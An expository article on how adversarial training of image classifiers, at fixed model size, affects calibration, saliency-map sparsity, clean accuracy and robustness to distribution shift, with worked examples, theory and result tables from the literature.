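# What adversarial training does to calibration, interpretability and generalization when model size is held fixed

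## Adversarial training and what a fixed-size comparison controls

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to withstand small hostile changes to its inputs. Researchers developed it as a security measure, and it is still one of the most effective defences of its kind. It has since drawn wider interest because robust models (models that withstand such attacks) may also differ from ordinary ones in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, how easily people can interpret them, and how they perform on unfamiliar data, all of which matter for safety. An engineer can add adversarial training to a network without changing its architecture or number of parameters. Comparing a matched pair (two copies of one network, one trained normally and one adversarially) is therefore a fairly direct test of whether robustness improves these properties or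 just tends to occur alongside them in more capable models.

### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that such a change exists for virtually any image a neural network classifies correctly, and that a person can hardly see it. The same networks tolerate a lot of random noise, because in most directions the boundary between two classes lies far from the image. An attacker looks for the few directions in which it lies close. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, and a one-step attack cut that to 6.4%.

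The attack budget, ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change, and its meaning depends on how that size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, while with an ℓ2 budget the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable as numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 on a 0–1 scale gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

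Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner maximum represents the attack, which uses the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss under that attack.

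Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual practice is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For the ℓ∞ norm it goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed small step in that direction.
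4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image as in normal training.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The one-step attack on the digits, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses a step of size ε.

PGD finds a strong attack, but not necessarily the strongest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that it comes close. Robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack) means little unless the attack is named. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

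A widely used variant, TRADES, makes the competition between accuracy and robustness explicit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin with an identity: the error rate under attack equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their training objective has a term for each part:

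L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image x. The second penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on x and on the attacked image x′, without using the correct label. The weight 1/λ scales this penalty. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, and robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. An experimenter can therefore change either the budget or the weight without changing the size of the network.

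### Measuring calibration, gradients and distribution shift

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence about 80 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main metric. One sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

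ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, acc is the share correct in the bin and conf is the average confidence there. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, and we use three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
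| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The ECE is 0.115. Because the formula takes absolute values, the score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and a model with every gap reversed would get the same score. This matters when a training method changes how confident a model is overall, because one model can be overconfident and another underconfident with the same ECE.

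Much miscalibration is easy to repair with temperature scaling. A classifier produces one raw score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before the conversion. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67%; with T = 2 it gets 51%. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues for using it in comparisons between models as well, because it removes differences in the overall level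 of confidence that can hide other trends. If a matched pair differs in ECE before scaling but not after, adversarial training has probably changed little beyond the overall level of confidence.

The basic object in interpretability is the input gradient, the direction of change in the pixel values that would most raise the score of a class. PGD follows the closely related gradient of the loss. Plotting the strength of each pixel's effect gives a saliency map, which shows what the output depends on. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported early studies in which the internal representations of robust networks seemed closer to human intuition, and treated this as a promising hypothesis that still needed confirmation.

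Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, comes in several kinds, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- Corruptions are artificial changes to existing test images, such as noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression.
- Natural shifts involve unmodified images that someone gathered in another way. ImageNetV2, for example, is a fresh test set for ImageNet, the standard thousand-class collection of photographs, and ordinary ImageNet models all score lower on it.
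- Broken spurious correlations arise when the training data contain a cue that accompanies the label without being part of it, like grass behind cows, and the cue then fails. The trouble here lies in what the network has already seen, as *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) puts it, more than in what it has not.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes in images often gave little or no robustness to natural ones.

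### Why hold size fixed

Correlations across published models are weak evidence on whether robustness itself improves calibration or reliability, because more capable models tend to be better at many things at once. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability, and found that around half of them mostly track it. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models often misclassify, had a rank correlation of 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy, while robustness to PGD had a correlation of −41.8% across 63 adversarially trained models. Capability is therefore a serious alternative explanation for only some safety properties, and Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments did not predict which ones.

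Comparing models of mixed sizes can also make robust models look badly calibrated even if robustness has no effect on calibration. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks learn to resist attacks better, and Guo and colleagues found that calibration error grew with depth and width in the networks of 2017. The correlation across a pool of models can even have the opposite sign from the difference within matched pairs. Holding architecture and size fixed rules out size as the explanation, because both models in a matched pair have the same number of parameters.

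Ren and colleagues are sceptical of requiring benchmark entries to hold the model constant, because follow-up work can easily ignore that norm, as happened with early measures of robustness to corruptions. I think this is a fair objection about how competition affects benchmarks, but it applies less to a controlled experiment designed to hold the model constant.

A result obtained at one model size also may not hold at another. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though they performed well with ordinary training.

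### What fixed size leaves uncontrolled

The most obvious difference that remains at a fixed model size is clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training itself causes this drop, so matching the two networks beforehand can't prevent it. The drop also affects the choice of calibration metric. The Brier score, a common measure of probabilistic predictions, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and Ren and colleagues found that it correlated 98.5% with accuracy across vision models. They grant that it may isolate calibration when one compares techniques on a single model, but they recommend the root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE, both for that use and for comparisons across models. In a matched pair, the adversarially trained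 network would tend to get a worse Brier score even if it were perfectly calibrated. ECE is less affected by the difference in accuracy.

Adversarial training also uses more compute than ordinary training on a model of the same size. With seven PGD steps, each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations, and Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. Most matched comparisons don't include an ordinary network trained with ten times the compute, so they can't rule out that the extra computation alone would have produced the same changes.

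Models of the same size can also differ in their training recipes. Guo and colleagues found that less weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made calibration worse. If a research group tunes weight decay separately for its robust model, a difference in ECE could come from the tuning. Extra data is a bigger concern for distribution shift, because training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that Taori and colleagues found to help on several natural shifts. If only the robust model gets additional training images, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of adversarial training.

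Even a comparison of two models perfectly matched on data, recipe and compute estimates the effect of adversarial training rather than of robustness alone, because adversarial training also changes a network in other ways. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, lists some unwanted changes: lower clean accuracy, larger gaps in accuracy between classes, and greater exposure to attacks that reveal which examples were in the training data. If calibration improves, the cause could be robustness or another change produced by adversarial training.

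A network can go through adversarial training and still have almost no robustness. Engineers often train on one-step attacks to save compute, but this sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, falls to nearly 0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not fall.

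Piccininni and Stensrud (2026), in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms*, imagine a trial of plastic surgery in which every treated patient receives both an operation and a risky anaesthetic. Separating their effects would take a four-arm trial that also includes the operation with a safer anaesthetic, and the anaesthetic alone. A matched pair likewise has only two of the four arms. It lacks robustness without adversarial training, and adversarial training without robustness. Other methods of making a network robust can approximate the first missing arm. Catastrophic overfitting comes near the second, but it is a rather poor control because it also distorts the network in other ways.

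### Why adjusting for clean accuracy changes the question

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and its total effect on an outcome includes any change caused by that drop. Adjusting for clean accuracy, for instance by comparing only models with equal clean accuracy, aims to estimate only the part of the effect not caused by the drop. That can be a sensible goal, but simple adjustment often fails to achieve it.

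Controlling for clean accuracy is a problem because it is a post-treatment variable, meaning that adversarial training itself affects it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises, as a general rule, against controlling for such variables when estimating causal effects. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) divides the resulting departure from the total effect into the effect that would have passed through the controlled variable, which the adjustment blocks, and unintended bias from other mechanisms.

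Suppose an adversarially trained network has 87% clean accuracy and we want to compare it with an ordinarily trained network that has the same accuracy. The ordinary version of that network scores 95%, so we have to find a worse one, perhaps an older architecture or a network whose training stopped early. The two networks then have the same accuracy but differ in the quality of their design or training, which may itself affect calibration. Statisticians call this collider bias, and Piccininni and Stensrud point out that it can produce an association even where the treatment has no effect on any individual. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a comparison at equal values of a post-treatment variable generally has a causal meaning only if the treatment doesn't change that variable, and adversarial training changes clean accuracy.

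Piccininni and Stensrud prove that there are exceptions. For a yes-or-no event such as death during a trial, the simple comparison among survivors can be valid if the treatment and the other causes of the event act through independent mechanisms. Clean accuracy seems unlikely to meet an analogous condition. The collapse of the small networks shows that how much adversarial training reduces accuracy depends on the network's capacity, so adversarial training interacts with the other causes of accuracy.

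Taori and colleagues provide a case where the choice reverses the answer. They define two measures of how an intervention affects accuracy on shifted data. Relative robustness is the shifted accuracy of a model with the intervention minus that of the same model without it. Effective robustness is the model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. One of their tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, scores each classifier on its worst frame in each short run of nearly identical video frames. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points. Their average relative robustness, which they computed for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points.

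Both numbers are right. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between the easy frame and the worst one than their clean accuracy would predict, but they still classified fewer of the worst frames correctly than their ordinary counterparts did. Someone deciding whether to apply adversarial training to a given network needs the second number, which is the total effect. The first is informative about stability, but its baseline is a line fitted through ordinary models of many sizes and architectures, so the adjustment reintroduces the differences that comparing matched models removes.

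## What theory predicts about accuracy, confidence and gradients

Researchers use exactly solvable mathematical models to explain why adversarial training changes accuracy, confidence and gradients. Deep networks may not behave the same way, but the models show which assumptions each prediction depends on.

### A problem in which robustness must cost accuracy

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

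- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η (eta) is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

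Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by this amount against the label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in each feature and far too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this problem. Against a budget of at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

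robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

The 19% figure follows from simple arithmetic. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so on that 5% it has to follow the weak features at least four times in five. The attack produces the same conflict on the other 95% of inputs, except that now the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong. The two cases look identical in the classifier's input, so it again follows the weak features at least four times in five. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. If some of its clean errors fall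 outside the original 5%, its accuracy under attack is lower still.

More training data would not help, because the bound follows from the data distribution. For a linear classifier with slightly different settings, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both equal to p. Adversarial training puts zero weight on the weak features because, under attack, each one points to the wrong class on average. Unlike spurious cues that fail on new data, these features are real evidence about the label, so discarding them lowers clean accuracy.

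### The dispute over real images

Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training is inherent, though in the abstract of their preprint they write only that it may be.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes lie too far apart for the toy problem to apply. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale:

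| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget ε | Distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Test images were slightly further from the training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

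If all classes are at least 2r apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from the input to each class and chooses the nearest. An image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so after a change smaller than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from the rest. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed.

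This classifier requires knowing every possible image in each class, but Yang and colleagues could only measure samples. They acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution. I think this caveat is serious, because data from the toy problem would pass the same test. Samples in many dimensions tend to be far apart whether or not the classes overlap. In 50,000 samples with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that problem is both robust and 99% accurate.

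Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. People can usually still recognize an image after an attack within the usual size limit, and Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, take this to mean that such a classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that people are often far from perfect on vision benchmarks and that models outperform them on some, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. Human performance therefore limits how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be robust, but it doesn't show that the loss is zero.

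Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, adversarial training may not find it from limited data. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression on three features whose true weights are (1, 0, c). A single training example, (0, 0, 1), determines only c, and a method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data returns (0, 0, c). Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes the result to (½, ½, c). This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second weight, which was right, wrong. If the first two features have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error on new inputs goes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. The extra example therefore makes the model worse whenever λ₂ > 3λ₁, even though its label is correct. The harm disappears once there is enough data to determine every weight.

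A fair amount of evidence from deep networks supports this explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so it fit the attacked data but generalized poorly. On SVHN, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data and argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize.

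Tsipras and colleagues observed an apparently opposite pattern. With very small training sets, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the gain became a loss as they added data. Both patterns could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

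Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy, robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a new model trains adversarially on both these and the original data. They prove that this removes the loss of clean accuracy in noise-free linear regression. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the loss but did not remove it. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, while an ordinary network trained on the same extra images reached 96.4%.

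Even when robustness must reduce clean accuracy, the loss can be tiny. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) compares the best possible classifier for clean inputs with the best one under an ℓ∞ attack, for two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means. It proves that for small ε the two classifiers' clean accuracies differ by at most an amount of order ε². The best clean classifier minimizes clean error, so the error curve is flat at that point, and changing the weights in proportion to ε raises the error only in proportion to ε². For example, with two unit-variance features whose means are 2 and 1, clean accuracy falls by about 0.002 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and about 0.008 at ε = 0.2.

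This doesn't contradict the toy problem, because "small" here means small compared with the signal in the features. For the toy problem's weak features, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' conditions become ε ≤ η/2, a quarter of the budget at which Tsipras and colleagues' bound starts to apply.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) extends the optimistic result beyond normal distributions. It proves that, for classifiers of any shape, the best robust boundary lies within a distance of order ε from the best clean boundary, or of order √ε if the clean boundary has corners. The two classes are equally likely at the clean boundary, so moving it a short distance t lowers accuracy by only about t². The loss of accuracy is therefore of order ε² for smooth boundaries and at most of order ε for boundaries with corners.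 But the constants depend on the data and typically grow with the number of input dimensions, which is large for images.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on restricted classes of model, including Nakkiran's argument that robust classification needs a more complex model than accurate classification does. Size matters in some cases, since Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks collapsed. But Raghunathan and colleagues note that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

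The proposed causes differ in what they assume and in what would remove the cost:

| Cause of the accuracy cost | Main assumption | With unlimited data | With a more flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack reverses useful features | The budget exceeds the signal in those features, and the others are imperfect | Remains | Remains |
| The best boundary moves slightly | The budget is small compared with the signal | Remains, at order ε² for smooth boundaries | Remains |
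| The model is too simple | No model of that kind is both robust and accurate | Remains | Can disappear |
| There is too little data | A robust and accurate model exists, and the network can represent it | Disappears | Need not change |

The trade-off can also depend on the norm used to measure the attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who shifts the whole test distribution, and finds a trade-off even with unlimited data in all three settings studied. In one of them, linear classification of two normal distributions, the trade-off disappears when the attack is measured in the ℓ2 norm.

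For benchmark images at the usual perturbation budgets, a shortage of training data probably explains much of the drop in accuracy from adversarial training, though nobody has shown that it explains the whole drop. Both networks in a matched pair usually train on the same limited data, so the drop will appear in the comparison whether or not it is inherent.

### How the penalty on weights affects confidence

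Lower confidence can be appropriate. In the toy problem, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, so its confidence should be 95%. Calibration worsens only if confidence and accuracy fall by different amounts.

Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, is simple enough to show the effect of adversarial training on confidence. It gives the probability that y = 1 as σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its loss on an example is

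log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the exponent by −y(w·δ). To raise the loss as much as possible within an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by ε in whichever direction hurts, which adds ε|wᵢ| for feature i. These terms add up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of their absolute values. The worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

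Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first derived this loss in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), although their printed formula also multiplies the ε term by y, apparently by mistake. The loss penalizes large weights, which produce probabilities near 0 or 1, so it usually lowers confidence.

An example with one feature shows the size of the effect. Let x be normally distributed with mean y and variance 1, where the labels y = ±1 are equally common. The true probability that y = 1 is then σ(2x), so ordinary training on unlimited data gives a weight of w = 2 and perfect calibration. The attack lowers yx by ε, so adversarial training in effect fits data with mean (1 − ε)y and gives w = 2(1 − ε), which is 1.5 when ε = 0.25. Both models predict the sign of x and are right 84% of the time. But at x = 1 the true probability is 88%, while the adversarially trained model gives 82%,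 so it is underconfident.

Suppose instead that ordinary training on a small sample had overshot to w = 2.5, which gives 92% at x = 1. Reducing the weight by 0.5 would fix the calibration exactly. Reducing it by 1 would lower the reported probability to 82%, a larger error than the original and in the opposite direction. Shrinking the weights therefore improves calibration only if the ordinary model was overconfident and the reduction isn't too large.

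Adversarial training can also raise confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues note that its penalty, unlike weight decay, is inside the loss, so it shrinks on examples that the model already classifies confidently. In the toy problem with only the strong feature and p = 0.95, ordinary training gives a weight of 2.94 and the correct confidence of 95%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.5 gives a weight of 3.36 and a confidence of 96.7%. The weight grows because the attack halves the margin on the 95% of inputs that the model gets right, and a larger weight partly restores it. The derivation therefore predicts lower confidence mainly when many inputs lie near the boundary.

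Theory gives some reason to expect ordinary models to start out overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression without any penalty on the weights is overconfident at every confidence level above 50% when the data follow a logistic model. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of training examples, and it occurs even when examples far outnumber features. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different output function that produces underconfidence at some levels, so the result is not universal.

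Their formula for the calibration error depends on the length of the learned weight vector and the angle between it and the true one. Bai and colleagues point out that a penalty generally helps if it shortens the vector without turning it too far from the true direction. Adversarial training often both shortens and turns the vector, since in simple cases it shrinks every weight by the same amount and sets small ones to zero. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, derived exact formulas for the effect of a more common penalty, on the squared weights, and used them to study how the penalty's strength affects over- and underconfidence.

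If adversarial training only shortens the weight vector, temperature scaling can achieve the same calibration with less compute. In the one-feature example, dividing the weight of 1.5 by a temperature of 0.75 restores it to 2. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt scaling, which adds a fitted offset to temperature scaling, can calibrate a broad class of high-dimensional linear models. In the linear theory, any difference in calibration that remains after rescaling must therefore come from a change in the direction of the weights.

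### Why ℓ∞ training should produce sparse gradients

In a linear model the input gradient of the score is w, so the penalty ε‖w‖₁ is also a penalty on the gradient. Something similar holds for nonlinear models when ε is small. Mehrabi and colleagues describe a known approximation in which the average loss under attack equals the ordinary average loss plus ε times the average size of the loss gradient. That size is measured in the dual norm, which gives the most that an attack of unit size can change the loss to first order. The dual norm is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks.

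An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2. An ℓ∞ attacker can do twice as much damage to a model with the second gradient by changing all four inputs at once.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this intuition into a theorem in October 2026. It covers two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The training objective has three parts:

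1. The ordinary average loss on n training examples.
2. A robustness term, which measures how far an attack of size ε can push the output in the harmful direction, averaged over the training examples.
3. Weight decay with strength λ.

Lunk and colleagues let the number of examples and the number of hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The rates have to match. One permitted choice is as many hidden units as examples, with ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives ε = 0.01 for a million examples. They prove that the trained networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a function f that achieves the lowest possible expected loss. Among all functions that tie for this, f minimizes

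(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α · (complexity of f)

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient and α is the limit of λ/ε. The complexity term, called the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest total weight decay with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For a linear model the sum becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a combination that statisticians already use to obtain sparse weights. For a nonlinear model, Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish at many data points and to be sparse at the rest, which lie near the decision boundary. A saliency map drawn from such a gradient would highlight few pixels.

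The proof's assumptions differ considerably from practice. Real networks have many layers and a finite width, and engineers train them with a fixed perturbation budget ε rather than one that shrinks to zero. The proof also requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as ε. The objective matches the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues exactly only for particular losses. For other losses it is a close variant, similar to TRADES, but Lunk and colleagues found that it gave very similar results to Mądry's method in their experiments.

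Another limitation is that the theorem's gradient term matters in the limit only if several functions tie for the lowest expected loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, there are no ties given the theorem's assumptions, because the loss is strictly convex and so has at most one minimizer. Lunk and colleagues' illustration uses data with an ambiguous strip between the classes, where many boundaries are equally good. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the pressure towards sparse gradients has to come from the penalty at a budget above zero. The approximation for small ε describes that penalty, but the limit theorem does not.

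A small ℓ1 norm doesn't guarantee sparsity. Halving all of a model's scores halves the norm but leaves the pattern of the saliency map unchanged, so a drop in confidence could look like a gain in sparsity. Lunk and colleagues also measured Hoyer sparsity, which is a better check because it ignores overall scale. In their deeper networks, it rose with the ℓ∞ budget but did not rise under ℓ2 training, as the dual norms predict. The theory concerns only how many pixels matter, so a sparse map could still highlight pixels that mean nothing to a person.

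## Clean accuracy and transfer in matched pairs

On CIFAR-10, a network trained adversarially at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 has clean accuracy about 8 to 13 percentage points lower than the same network trained normally. New training methods have recovered only a small part of this loss when model size and training data stay the same. Yet adversarially trained ImageNet networks are often a better starting point than ordinary ones for learning other tasks.

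### How the loss grows with the attack budget

Tsipras and colleagues made some of the early measurements. Their small residual network reached 92.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 89.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1 (99.4%, against 99.3% with ordinary training), but reduced it by about two points at 0.3.

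Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because the network never sees an unaltered image. To test this, Tsipras and colleagues made half of each training batch clean. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7%, still well below 92.2%, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. Mixing in clean images therefore mostly trades robustness for accuracy.

They also explained why adversarial training can help when training data are very scarce. A network with few examples can't learn a good ordinary classifier anyway, and the attacked images act as extra training data that teach it to ignore small pixel changes. Ignoring these changes may matter less on CIFAR-10, which would explain why MNIST benefited most.

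Another of their experiments produced robustness without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels of MNIST images of 5s and 7s by how strongly each correlates with the label, then trained ordinary linear classifiers on only the top-ranked pixels. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. With only a few strong pixels, the ordinary classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. In this simple case, at least, the loss of accuracy comes with robustness and is not a side effect of training on attacked images.

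Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained two architectures at five budgets on three datasets. WideResNet-28-10 is a much wider network than ResNet-18, and Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class set of small photographs. The table gives clean accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Loss at 8/255 (points) |
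|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 88.5 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 18.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 10.0 |

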